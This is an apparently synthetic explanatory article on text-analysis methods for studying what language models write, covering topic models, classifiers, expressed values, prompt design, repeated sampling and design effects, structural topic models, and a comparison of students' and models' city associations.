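# Topic modelling and text-analysis methods for studying language model responses

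## What text analysis of model responses measures

Text analysis of language model responses is a set of methods for finding out what a model tends to write. Researchers send a model many prompts, keep the replies, and use software to sort, count and compare them. Much of the approach comes from the social sciences. The overview *Text as data* describes a long tradition of analysing texts to learn about the actors who produced them. Before computers, people read the documents and coded them by hand into categories that a researcher had drawn up. When the author is a model, it is less clear what researchers can learn about it from the text. Many hope to learn about the model's values, but how far its text can reveal them is an open question.

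Suppose a user asks two assistants whether she should lend her brother $3,000. Assistant A replies that he is family, that people who can help a sibling through a bad year generally should, and that she would want the same from him. Assistant B replies that she is allowed to say no, that his debts are his own, and that she should offer only what she could stand to lose.

One pair of replies provides almost no evidence of how the two assistants differ. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so A might talk about boundaries on the next attempt. B might soften if the user mentioned that her brother was ill. Ten thousand replies from each assistant, to many versions of the question, would provide much stronger evidence. Researchers could measure how often A brings up family duty, whether B does so less often on identical prompts, and whether the difference remains when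 the brother becomes a sister or the sum drops to 50 dollars. They might also find considerations they had not thought to look for, such as whether the user's husband knows about the loan. The replies would not directly show the reasons for these patterns.

A response is the text that a model returns to a prompt, and a corpus is a set of responses under study. *ProToMEx* (2026) formally defines a corpus in the usual way, as a collection $D = \{d_1, \ldots, d_m\}$ of $m$ documents, each a sequence of words from a fixed vocabulary $V$. For the two assistants together, $m$ is 20,000.

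Software has to turn responses into numbers before it can compare them. The older method is to count words, so that each response becomes a list with one count for every word in the vocabulary, most of them zero. By that measure, "family comes first" and "blood is thicker than water" have nothing in common, because they share no words. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together, and a decent embedding would put those two sayings near each other. However, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary embeddings are hard to interpret and give the researcher little control over which property is compared. Two responses may be close together because both defend family duty, or because both are cheerful and full of bullet points.

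### Finding categories and applying them

Some methods find categories in the corpus itself.

- A topic model is a statistical model that describes each text as a mixture of topics, each topic being a set of word probabilities. It produces a list of probable words for every topic and a set of topic shares for every response. In the lending corpus one topic might favour "brother", "family" and "support" and another "repay" and "agreement", and a given response might be 70% family and 30% repayment.
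- Clustering groups texts by similarity, without labels given in advance. It produces groups of responses, which have no names until a person or a language model reads some of the members and supplies them.

According to *Efficient Clustering from Distributions over Topics* (2020), strict clustering puts each document in one group, while a topic model lets a document belong to several topics in different proportions.

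Other methods apply categories that researchers have already settled on. Any procedure that does this is a classifier, and there are several kinds.

- A dictionary is a list of words for each category ("duty", "loyalty", "obligation"), and it produces a count of matches.
- A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, and it produces a label for each new response, often with a probability attached.
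- An LLM annotator is a language model that researchers prompt to label or score texts. It produces the label or score and, on request, a written reason.

Friedman, Benkler and colleagues (2024), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations in Corpora*, call finding categories bottom-up analysis and applying them top-down analysis. Top-down analysis suits a researcher who already knows which values matter, but it misses anything not on the researcher's list. For example, a classifier with labels only for "family duty" and "boundaries" will not identify the husband as a theme. Many projects therefore do both. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, clustered real users' prompts to find which political issues people raise, then used a language model to classify the stance of responses on each issue.

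### Expressed values and their neighbours

A label such as "family duty" could describe several different things about a response. Here it refers to an expressed value, which is a consideration about what is good or right that is stated in a response or visibly shapes it. This definition is close to the one in *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. In that paper, a consideration counts as an AI value if it concerns what ought to be, as opposed to what is, and influences the model's reasoning or its choice of answer.

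A response can express a value without naming it. This idea comes from revealed preference theory in economics, in which choices show what the chooser ranks higher. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a user complains that his role at work does not fit him. An assistant that suggests reshaping the role expresses personal agency, and one that suggests treating the mismatch as a chance to build skills expresses professional growth. Likewise, if Assistant A proposes that the user postpone her holiday to find the money, it puts her brother's need above her own plans and so expresses family duty without using those words. Huang and colleagues identify these values from observable patterns in the responses and make no claim about the model's intrinsic properties.

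The topic of a response is what it is about. A and B wrote on the same topic, loans between siblings, but expressed different values. A response can also mention a value it does not express, because the user brought it up. Suppose the user adds that her mother expects the children to help each other. B might reply that her mother's sense of family obligation does not bind her. A word count would find many references to family duty in that response, even though it expresses autonomy. *VAL-Bench* (2025) deals with this problem by annotating each prompt for the values it invites, and then annotating which of those values the response demonstrates.

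Friedman and colleagues divide statements more finely, into observations, evaluations and agendas. "Loans between siblings often go unpaid" is an observation, "your brother is careless with money" is an evaluation, and "you should put the terms in writing" is an agenda. The observation appears empirical, but an assistant that mentions the unpaid loans and omits the siblings who were glad they helped is probably steering the user too.

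A stance is a position for or against something, in this case lending the money. The scale in *IssueBench* has five steps from only pro to only con, with neutral or ambivalent responses in the middle and a separate label for refusals. Responses with the same stance can express different values. One may recommend the loan by appealing to loyalty, and another because the brother has a sound plan for paying it back. Family duty can even be a reason not to lend, if an unpaid loan might split the family.

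Style is how a response is written, such as whether it is warm or dry, long or short, in paragraphs or bullet points. Researchers disagree about whether some features of style are also values. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) tells its human annotators that values are character traits or behaviours expressed in text, and gives humour as an example. By that definition, a joke about brothers in A's response would count as a value, whereas the narrower definition would count it only if some consideration about what is good lay behind it. Even Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* blurs the distinction by including warmth and brevity among its value labels. There is a case for including them, since a short answer may reflect respect for the user's time, but it may also reflect no value at all.

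Writing style distorts value scores most when researchers compare models, because a model that writes longer or more effusive responses has more chances to mention any value. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) raises this problem and subtracts each model's own mean from its scores. Suppose an LLM annotator scores responses from 1 to 6 on each value in a list. Model A, which is effusive, averages 5.0 across the list and scores 5.2 for honesty, while model B, which is terse, averages 3.0 and scores 4.0 for honesty. A's raw honesty score is higher, but after the subtraction A has +0.2 and B has +1.0, so honesty is more distinctive of B. The subtraction also removes any real difference in how strongly the two models express values overall.

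A disposition is a stable tendency of the model that would explain and predict its behaviour across situations. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) use the word in nearly this sense in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, for the underlying tendencies that shape responses in social contexts. They take the term from research on human personality. If A has a disposition towards family duty, it should show both when a user asks about missing a sister's wedding for a work trip and when a user asks about taking in an elderly father. A single response can't show this consistency. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) treats value expression as the combined result of a model's inherent dispositions, the context in the prompt, and the model's reasoning before it answers. A researcher who has only the response sees only the combined effect of all three.

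### Three strengths of claim

The weakest claim that a corpus can support is that the text contains value language, for example that 3,100 of A's 10,000 responses contain the language of family duty. This claim is only about the documents, and its accuracy depends on the labelling. Friedman and colleagues note that the values their system extracts are not necessarily the ones the author intended. They treat these values as plausible implications of the text and warn against attributing them to whoever or whatever wrote it.

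A stronger claim is that the model tends to express the value in a given kind of conversation. Evidence for this claim depends as much on the prompts as on the responses. If half of the 10,000 prompts mentioned the mother's expectation, and 2,900 of the 3,100 responses came from that half, then A would bring up family duty in 58% of the conversations where the user had already raised it and in 4% of the others. The overall figure of 31% describes neither situation, and "A tends to promote family duty" would be a poor summary because A mostly brings it up when the user already has.

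*IssueBench*, by Röttger, Hinck and their co-authors, is a good example of how to support claims about a model's tendencies. It defines issue bias as a consistent tendency to express a particular stance on an issue. It combines 212 issues with thousands of templates from real requests, such as "write a blog about", and reports a clear tendency only when at least half of a model's responses on an issue take the same stance. The 50% threshold is arbitrary but explicit, and with so many templates, one odd phrasing cannot produce the result.

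The strongest claim is that model A has a disposition that explains and predicts its behaviour. To support this claim, researchers would have to show that A favours family duty in situations that weren't used to form the hypothesis. They would also have to rule out more mundane explanations, such as that A repeats the user's framing or plays a character set up by the prompt. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* distinguishes a model that merely simulates a value from one that consistently endorses it. Researchers who attribute values to models often qualify the claim. For example, in *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) infer some values from how well those values explain observed behaviour, without assuming that the model pursues them in every context.

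Others are wary of saying that a model "has" values. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) write of values "manifested in" models, and they recommend local claims, which cover a specific setting, over global ones. They also note that no finite set of outputs can formally guarantee how a model will behave. Huang and colleagues similarly concede that conversations alone cannot fully determine a model's underlying values. Nobody has formal guarantees about a person's values either, and a claim about a disposition can still earn some trust by predicting responses that nobody has yet collected.

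### Why researchers read free text

A simpler method than text analysis would be to give both assistants the questionnaire item "people should help their family even at a cost to themselves" and record how strongly each agrees. The answers would need no interpretation, and people could answer the same item for comparison.

Röttger, Hofmann and their co-authors object to survey questions because real users do not typically put them to an assistant. Much of the concern about models' values is about their influence on users, who ask for advice or for help with a blog post. The format also restricts the answer. The Political Compass Test, an online quiz that researchers have often given to models, has 62 propositions and four possible answers, none of them neutral, so researchers commonly instruct the model to pick one. If the model would otherwise have stayed neutral, the side it takes when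 forced to choose is weak evidence about its defaults. In free text, a model asked about lending money to a brother can reply that it depends on whether he paid back the last loan.

Questionnaires are still useful for comparing the values a model endorses with the text it writes. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), a model first rates ten basic values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory as things to encourage, discourage or leave neutral when advising a particular user. It then writes to that user, once directly and once after structured reasoning. The researchers can check whether the advice reflects the values the model endorsed in its ratings.

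Taubenfeld and colleagues turn questionnaire items into requests for advice. They first restate each item as a tendency in giving advice, because some items are ambiguous for an assistant. For example, an assistant asked about putting itself in another's shoes could, in the lending case, consider the brother's or the user's. They drop items that make no sense for a chatbot, such as sweating when anxious, and use the rest to build scenarios with two opposed courses of action. The model answers in its own words, and an LLM annotator decides which action the answer recommends. However, the prompts tell the model to commit to one course, which leaves less room for answers like "it depends" that make free text attractive.

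## Choosing prompts and collecting responses

Later analysis cannot recover what the prompts leave out. If every question in the lending corpus is about a brother who gambles, the responses cannot show how the assistants treat a brother who has lost his job, and no topic model will reveal the gap. Researchers take prompts from four main sources: logs of real conversations, templates that imitate those logs, requests that set two values against each other, and questionnaires with fixed answers. Logs come closest to what users see, and questionnaires are the easiest to score. The same model can appear to have different values depending on where the prompts come from.

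### Real and realistic prompts

Most real conversations have little to do with values. To build *IssueBench*, Röttger and colleagues gathered 1.77 million opening prompts from five public datasets and identified only 1.8% as relevant to political issues. Huang and colleagues also had to filter Claude's conversations to find subjective ones. Comparing models on real conversations raises a worse problem, because different people bring different requests to each model. If people take family troubles to Assistant A and business plans to Assistant B, A will write more about family regardless of its own tendencies.

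*IssueBench* sends every model the same requests, written in the language of real users. Annotators took about 8,700 requests for writing help and replaced the political issue in each with a blank, leaving spelling mistakes in place. For example, they kept the misspelling in a request for a "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment but blanked out the indictment. This produced 3,916 distinct templates. Combining them with 212 issues, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative framing, gave about 2.49 million prompts. The experiments used 1,000 of the templates and collected five responses per prompt from each of eight models, for a total of 25.44 million responses. For comparison, the earlier *LLM Tropes* study used 420 prompt variants for each political proposition.

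With neutral framing, every model met the 50% threshold for a clear tendency on 70% or more of the issues, but a user can easily change a model's stance by framing the issue differently. When prompts asked about an issue "being good", GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently favourable texts on 167 of the 212 issues, and when they asked about it "being bad", it wrote consistently unfavourable ones on 197. Responses to prompts from users who already hold opinions would therefore reflect compliance as much as the model's defaults. The design covers only single requests for writing help in English, and mechanically combining templates with issues produces some prompts that probably no user has ever sent, such as a request for a "very bad and chaotic rap" about the Yugoslav Wars.

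### Prompts that set values against each other

Ordinary requests seldom make a model choose between values. A response to a request for help with a cover letter, for example, can usually be both helpful and honest, so it doesn't show which value the model would put first if the two conflicted. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) built prompts that make values conflict. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values that Huang and colleagues had extracted from Claude's conversations. For each pair, one of three reasoning models wrote a user request that called for a trade-off between the two values.

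Neutral requests often let a model partly satisfy both values, so the researchers also generated two biased versions of each request, in which the user leans towards one value or the other. After they removed refusals and incomplete texts, more than 410,000 prompts remained. In one of them, a user about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

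Twelve models answered. For each prompt, Claude 4 Opus described what a response would look like at every point on a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and then matched the actual responses to those descriptions. The disagreement on a prompt $x$ with values $v_1$ and $v_2$ is the larger of two standard deviations:

$$D(x) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{SD}(r_1^v, \ldots, r_{12}^v)$$

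where $r_i^v$ is the score of model $i$ on value $v$. If six models score 5 on honesty and six score 2, the standard deviation is 1.5, which was the researchers' threshold for high disagreement. Any prompt that reaches it must have at least two models three or more points apart. Among a diverse set of 300,000 prompts, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

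The researchers then removed near-duplicates, keeping the more divisive prompts, which left 43,960 high-disagreement prompts. This set is useful for finding differences but poorly suited to estimating how common they are. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than 10% of the requests in this set, but that rate doesn't show how often it helps ordinary users. The prompts also underrepresent serious biological and chemical risks because the models that wrote the prompts often refused to write about those risks.

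A prompt can also fail to force a choice between values. Tim, who reused the 43,960 prompts in a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a prompt in which a volunteer asks how police recover deleted files, which is meant to set "legal justice" against "experience sharing". Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical guidance and scored 2 and 0, and neither value won. Across all the prompts, Tim's value rankings predicted the outcome of held-out trade-offs 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The results therefore give a fairly consistent order of values for some models but barely give one for others.

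### Fixed answers

Fixed answer options affect the opinions a model appears to hold. In the classic demonstration, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger and colleagues tested ten models available in January 2024 on the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test. Ten of the twelve earlier studies they reviewed had pressed the model to pick an option. Without that pressure, three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model, from Mistral, did so for only 76% of propositions. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 63 argued both sides and six were refusals.

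The team then reworded the opening question in ten ways that kept its meaning, using the two models that answered most readily. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral's model on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". When the researchers asked for a blog post or an opinion piece that took a clear stance, the majority answer changed on 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral's model. All of these changes were from agreement to disagreement. The format probably caused them, since random changes would go both ways. Free text was slightly more stable under rewording, but GPT-3.5 still contradicted itself on 13 propositions.

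Much larger forced-choice studies have followed. Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, collected 366,120 choices between A and B from eight models. The part on values covers all 45 pairs of Schwartz's ten values in seven professional domains, at three levels of severity and with three deadlines, for a total of 2,835 conditions with five variants each. The advantage over free text is that every model gets a complete ranking. Universalism (concern for all people and for nature) ranked first for four models, and security ranked first for the other four. But a choice does not show how strongly the model favours one value over the other.

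The models in Lee's study also wrote their own dilemmas from a description of the conditions, so each model answered slightly different questions. Lee acknowledges that a model that favours security might invent graver dangers. The models made the same choice in all five variants in 57% to 69% of conditions, and they repeated their choice 92% to 99% of the time when asked the same question weeks later. Lee concludes that the models are sensitive to framing and only slightly random.

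That is plausible, but the two figures are not comparable, because one requires five answers to match and the other only two. A model that made its usual choice in 90% of variants would give five matching answers 59% of the time, but any two answers would match 82% of the time. On that simple assumption, Lee's figures for the variants correspond to pairwise agreement of about 81% to 87%, much closer to the retest result. Lee also reports that at least three of the five variants agreed in every case, but this is always true with five answers and two options.

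### Format and length

Recent models still express different values in different formats. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* compares ten models' answers to a 40-item values questionnaire with their responses to 1,440 concrete conflicts. Relative to each model's average, benevolence and tradition scored higher in the conflicts for all ten models. Conformity scored lower for nine, and the mean drop was one point on a six-point scale. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) cite a study called STONIC, which found a median correlation of 0.04 between a model's questionnaire ranking of values and the ranking from its free text.

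Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found that asking a model to reason before answering a survey question, or changing how the software picks each word, can make its answers look more or less like those of human respondents.

Response length has a separate effect on results. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) gave models from five families 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions and a list of the values behind each action. In the short format, the model named an action, and an algorithm designed to rate players in team games credited the values behind that action. In the long format, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of preference. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and values that appeared earlier counted as more preferred.

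The preferences from short and long responses correlated only weakly, which may be partly because they were measured differently. Preferences from long responses of different lengths were measured the same way, and they also correlated weakly, although lists of 10 and 20 arguments resembled each other more than either resembled lists of 5. All the models had fewer than ten billion parameters, so the size of the effect could be quite different in current models. These results are still a good reason not to compare one model's short answers with another's essays.

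Comparisons between models seem to change less with format than absolute scores do. Didenko and colleagues gave twenty models scenarios with two defensible options. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale as the framing changed, but the models' ranking stayed roughly the same across roles, topics, languages and sampling settings. They did not test free text, but if it behaves the same way, "A expresses family duty more than B on these prompts" is a safer claim than "A expresses family duty in 31% of responses".

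### Repeated sampling

One response per prompt does not show how much of the result is due to chance. The main control over randomness is temperature, a setting that determines how often a model departs from its most probable next word. Some researchers set it to zero to get reproducible answers, but this can make a mild tendency look absolute. If model A recommends the loan in 60% of responses at an ordinary setting, it may recommend it every time at zero.

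Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers either. Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one model at that setting produced 80 different texts. *Do LLMs Have Values?* reports that at a low temperature of 0.2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers over five runs to more than half the questions in an emoji-guessing task. For claims about what users see, it is sensible to use the temperature that users get and collect several responses per prompt.

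However, 100 prompts sampled 50 times each are not 5,000 independent observations. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that half of a large pool of lending prompts mention the mother's expectation, and that A expresses family duty in 58% of responses to those prompts and 4% of responses to the rest, or 31% overall. If a researcher draws 100 prompts at random, the draw could include 60 that mention the mother, which would raise the expected rate to 36%, or only 40, which would lower it to 26%. Sampling each of these prompts another thousand times would not correct the imbalance.

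The design effect measures the loss. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance under simple random sampling. With $m$ responses to every prompt, it is approximately

$$\mathrm{DEFF} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $\rho$, the within-prompt correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts. In the example, each response either expresses family duty or does not, so the total variance is $0.31 \times 0.69 = 0.214$. The two groups of prompts lie 0.27 above and below the average, so the variance between prompts is $0.27^2 = 0.073$. That gives $\rho = 0.34$ and a design effect of $1 + 49 \times 0.34 = 17.7$. The 5,000 responses are worth about $5{,}000 / 17.7 = 283$ independent ones. The table shows what the same budget buys in other designs.

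| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% margin around 31% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 17.7 | 283 | ±5.4 points |
| 500 | 10 | 4.1 | 1,232 | ±2.6 points |
| 1,000 | 5 | 2.4 | 2,119 | ±2.0 points |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 5,000 | ±1.3 points |

With 100 prompts, the effective sample size cannot exceed $100 / 0.34$, or 294, however many responses the researcher collects. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same limit to repeated ratings of one item by one model, and finds that on one benchmark ten ratings were equivalent to between one and two independent ones. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of whom models name in their answers, 120 prompts with 20 responses each had a within-prompt correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 responses were equivalent to 407 independent ones. New prompts are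 therefore usually more useful than more responses per prompt, though estimating the correlation still requires a few responses per prompt.

When the number of responses varies between prompts, researchers can compute a clustered standard error directly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for it, which for a large sample comes very close to

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i d_{i,c}\Big)^2}$$

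Here $d_{i,c}$ is the score of response $i$ to prompt $c$ minus the overall mean, and $n$ is the number of responses. The formula sums the differences within each prompt before squaring them, so the error grows when responses to the same prompt fall on the same side of the mean. Paraphrases may also need to be grouped. If the claim is about family dilemmas in general, ten wordings of one lending dilemma form a single cluster.

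*Who Gets Named* points out that comparing two models on identical prompts is an exception. If the sample happens to include 60 prompts about the mother's expectation, both models answer all 60, so much of the sampling error cancels out of the difference between them. The researcher can subtract B's rate from A's on each prompt and then analyse the 100 differences.

### Keeping the comparison fair

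The cancellation works only if every model gets the same prompts, in the same paraphrases and with the same settings. Several paraphrases of each prompt, linked by a label, let the researcher check whether a result depends on one wording. If a prompt lists options, their order should vary too, because Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the option in the same position up to 92% of the time.

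Researchers should also record the system prompt, the text that a developer places before the user's message. Instructions about a role can substantially change the values in a response. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, each of ten models argued on behalf of a role that favoured a value, argued on behalf of a role that opposed it, and answered with no role. The scores fell in the expected order for 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value. The exact model version and the date also matter, because companies update models, sometimes under the same name. Eight of the twelve Political Compass studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed did not report the sampling settings.

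Refusals need a separate category because how researchers count them can reverse a comparison. Suppose model A refuses 40 of 100 prompts and expresses family duty in 30 of the 60 it answers, while model B answers all 100 and expresses it in 40. B has the higher rate across all prompts (40% to 30%), but A has the higher rate across the prompts each model answered (50% to 40%). *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a survey study with free-text answers, includes only questions that every model answered. This makes the comparison fair but drops the questions that some models answered and others refused, so researchers should also report refusal rates with the result.

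Length is harder to control. Researchers can ask for a fixed number of words, but judging by Nair and Wang's results, this may change which values appear. They can instead let the models write freely, then compare responses of similar length or report rates per hundred words as well as per response. Any cap on length should be high, since a response that is cut off may lose its final recommendation. It is best to store the original text and analyse a copy without headings and bullet points, so that the software does not group responses by layout.

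## Finding topics with word-count models

One person would need about two months to read 20,000 responses about loans between siblings, at a minute each. A topic model can give a rough picture of the same corpus in minutes, using only counts of the words in each response. It works well for finding themes nobody had thought to look for, but poorly for finding values, because the counts leave out most of what distinguishes one piece of advice from another.

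### How latent Dirichlet allocation works

The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation, or LDA. *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) starts from an imagined process that produces a text. The process uses $K$ topics, each of which assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary. It generates a response as follows.

1. It draws a set of topic shares for the response, such as 70% family and 30% repayment. The shares come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of proportions that add up to one.
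2. For each word, it picks a topic at random according to those shares.
3. It picks the word itself at random from that topic's word probabilities.

Nobody writes this way, and neither does a language model. The process is useful because it gives every word in every response a definite probability:

$$p(w \mid d) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_{d,k}\,\phi_{k,w}$$

Here $\theta_{d,k}$ is the share of topic $k$ in response $d$, and $\phi_{k,w}$ is the probability of word $w$ in topic $k$. Suppose the word "support" has a probability of 0.05 in the family topic and 0.01 in the repayment topic. In a response that is 70% family and 30% repayment, its probability is $0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.01 = 0.038$.

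A researcher has only the words, so the software must estimate the topics and their shares from them. It starts with a rough guess at the topics and estimates which topic each word probably came from. The family topic contributes 0.035 of the 0.038 probability for "support", so the software assigns about 92% of that occurrence to family and 8% to repayment. It then adds up these fractions within each response to update the response's topic shares, and across the corpus to update each topic's word probabilities. The software repeats the two steps until the fit stops improving. An exact calculation is not feasible, so Blei and colleagues use an approximation that follows the same two steps.

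Words that often occur in the same responses tend to end up in the same topic. The software doesn't use the meaning or order of the words, and people name the topics. When Blei and colleagues fitted 100 topics to 16,000 Associated Press news articles, they named one of them "Education". Its top fifteen words include "school", "students" and "teachers", but also "Haiti" and the surnames of two Haitian leaders of the 1980s. In an article about a grant from the William Randolph Hearst Foundation, LDA split the words of the foundation's name among several topics. In a footnote, Blei and colleagues make "no epistemological claims" for topics beyond their use in describing word probabilities, a caution that later users have often forgotten.

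### Choices that affect the topics

Researchers usually begin by removing common words such as "the" and "at", which would otherwise dominate every topic. Many also reduce words to a stem, so that "lend", "lends" and "lending" count as one word, and drop words that occur in only a few texts. A corpus of model responses also needs pruning of words that appear in nearly every response, such as "brother" and "money" in responses to the lending prompts, because they do little to distinguish one response from another. It needs pruning of stock phrases too, such as an offer of further help, because these can form a topic of their own.

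LDA treats each response as a single mixture of topics, so if most long responses discuss family loyalty, the user's savings and a written agreement, it may merge the three themes. Splitting responses into paragraphs often separates such themes, since words in one paragraph are more likely to concern the same thing. Standard errors still need to be clustered by prompt. Very short texts contain too few words that occur together, though having many texts can partly make up for this.

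The researcher also has to choose the number of topics. No number is "right" for a corpus, according to *stm* (2019), Roberts, Stewart and Tingley's guide to a widely used software package for topic models. The package can compare models with different numbers of topics by how well each predicts words left out when it was fitted, and by measures such as coherence, which is higher when a topic's top words tend to occur together. *Structural Topic Models for Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Roberts, Stewart and colleagues, 2014) suggests that a collection of academic articles may need 50 to 100 topics, but that answers to a focused survey question may need only a few. The lending corpus is more like the survey answers. With three topics, words about the user's husband would probably be grouped into a general family topic, while with sixty, family duty might split into one topic about brothers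 and another about sisters.

The topics also depend on the starting guess, because fitting improves it in small steps and can stop at a solution that no small step improves, even if a much better one exists. The *stm* guide recommends deriving the starting guess from which words occur together. The same corpus then gives the same topics every time, though they can still be poor. Another option is to fit the model from many random starts and check whether the conclusions agree. In an experiment on attitudes to immigration, Roberts and colleagues used 50 starts, kept the ten best models according to their selection procedure, and found very similar topics and effects in all ten.

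### Comparing authors with the structural topic model

LDA makes no use of who wrote a response. A researcher could fit it to the whole lending corpus and then compare the average topic shares of assistants A and B, but the structural topic model does both jobs at once. It lets topic shares depend on covariates, which are recorded facts about each text, such as which model wrote it or whether the prompt mentioned the user's mother. In place of the Dirichlet distribution, it uses

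$$\theta_d \sim \mathrm{LogisticNormal}(X_d\gamma, \Sigma)$$

where $X_d$ lists the covariates of response $d$, $\gamma$ holds their coefficients, and $\Sigma$ allows some topics to occur together more often than others. A logistic normal distribution draws ordinary numbers and converts them into shares that add up to one. In simulations by Roberts and colleagues, this model recovered known effects more reliably than the two-stage method with LDA, whose estimates varied much more from one simulated dataset to the next. Another method, BERTopic, groups texts by their embeddings and compares authors only afterwards, and *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic* (2026) describes that comparison as purely descriptive.

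A second kind of covariate, for topic content, affects the words used within a topic. It can pick up differences that a covariate for topic shares cannot. For example, A and B might devote equal space to family, but A might prefer the word "loyalty" and B "obligation".

The coefficients in $\gamma$ are hard to read because they are on a transformed scale. The software therefore runs a regression with the topic share as the outcome, allowing for uncertainty in the estimated shares. A coefficient in this regression is a difference in average share. In the *stm* guide's example of American political blogs from 2008, the coefficient for liberal blogs on one topic is −0.002, with a standard error of 0.003. Liberal blogs gave that topic 0.2 percentage points less of their text than conservative ones, which is no evidence of a difference because the estimate is smaller than its standard error. In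 the immigration experiment, some participants were encouraged to write about their worries and others wrote about immigration in general. The worried group gave 28 percentage points more of their answers to a topic about jobs, welfare and crime, with a 90% confidence interval from 23 to 33.

Suppose the same analysis of the lending corpus gives B a coefficient of −0.12 on the family topic, because the topic takes up 42% of A's average response and 30% of B's. B may still write as much about family as A does. If A writes 200 words and B writes 280, both devote 84 words to family, and B adds more about repayment. Topic shares sum to one, so adding words on one topic lowers the shares of the others. Response length therefore needs checking before the coefficient is interpreted. The regression also treats responses as independent, so its standard errors will be too small if each prompt produced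 many responses.

### Human and model answers in consumer research

France and Albinsson (2026), in *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models*, used structural topic models to test whether language models can stand in for human participants in market research. The human answers came from 173 students at a large university in the southeastern United States. In a paper booklet, they listed up to four impressions, words, images or feelings about each of five cities: Las Vegas, Los Angeles, Nashville, New Orleans and New York. They also completed sentences about a good or a terrible visit to each city.

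The researchers gave similar tasks to six language models, including three versions of ChatGPT, using five prompts and five temperatures from 1.0 to 1.8. The simplest prompt asked the model to imagine being a student from the Southeast, a second asked for creativity, and a third also asked the model to sample from the full range of possible answers. The last two added 10 or 50 of the students' own answers. The researchers collected about 173 responses for each combination, to match the size of the human sample.

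The researchers first compared how varied the students' and models' vocabularies were. Higher temperatures and longer prompts both increased variety, but most models still spread their words less evenly than the students did. For word associations, Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the students' overall diversity at a temperature of 1.8 with the third prompt. To see whether equally varied answers were also about the same things, the researchers then fitted one structural topic model to the students' associations and another to Gemini's, each with nine topics and with the city as a covariate.

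The two sets had largely similar topics, including crowds, nightlife and expense, but the top words show that the emphasis differed.

| Theme | Students | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Casinos and gambling | Among the top words of four topics | In no topic's top words |
| Homelessness | Among the top words of one topic | In no topic's top words |
| Nashville hot chicken | No topic | A topic of its own |
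| Bachelorette parties | No topic | A topic of its own |
| Music | One topic on country, jazz and concerts | Spread over compounds such as "jazzsoaked" and "honkytonk" |

Gemini mentioned casinos too rarely for the topic model to form a topic around them. Some students mentioned bachelorette parties, as did Gemini and ChatGPT 4.1. When the researchers ranked phrases by how specific they were to each city, these parties were in the top ten for Nashville in both models' responses, but not in the students'.

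France and Albinsson also noticed that much of Gemini's variety came from compound adjectives such as "walletemptying" and "gumboscented" rather than from a wider range of subjects. Word counts can mislead here because a topic model treats "jazzsoaked", "jazzfilled" and "jazz" as three unrelated words. The researchers may have added to the problem by removing punctuation, which would turn "wallet-emptying" into a single rare word. If they had replaced each hyphen with a space, Gemini's vocabulary might have looked less varied and its topics more like the students'.

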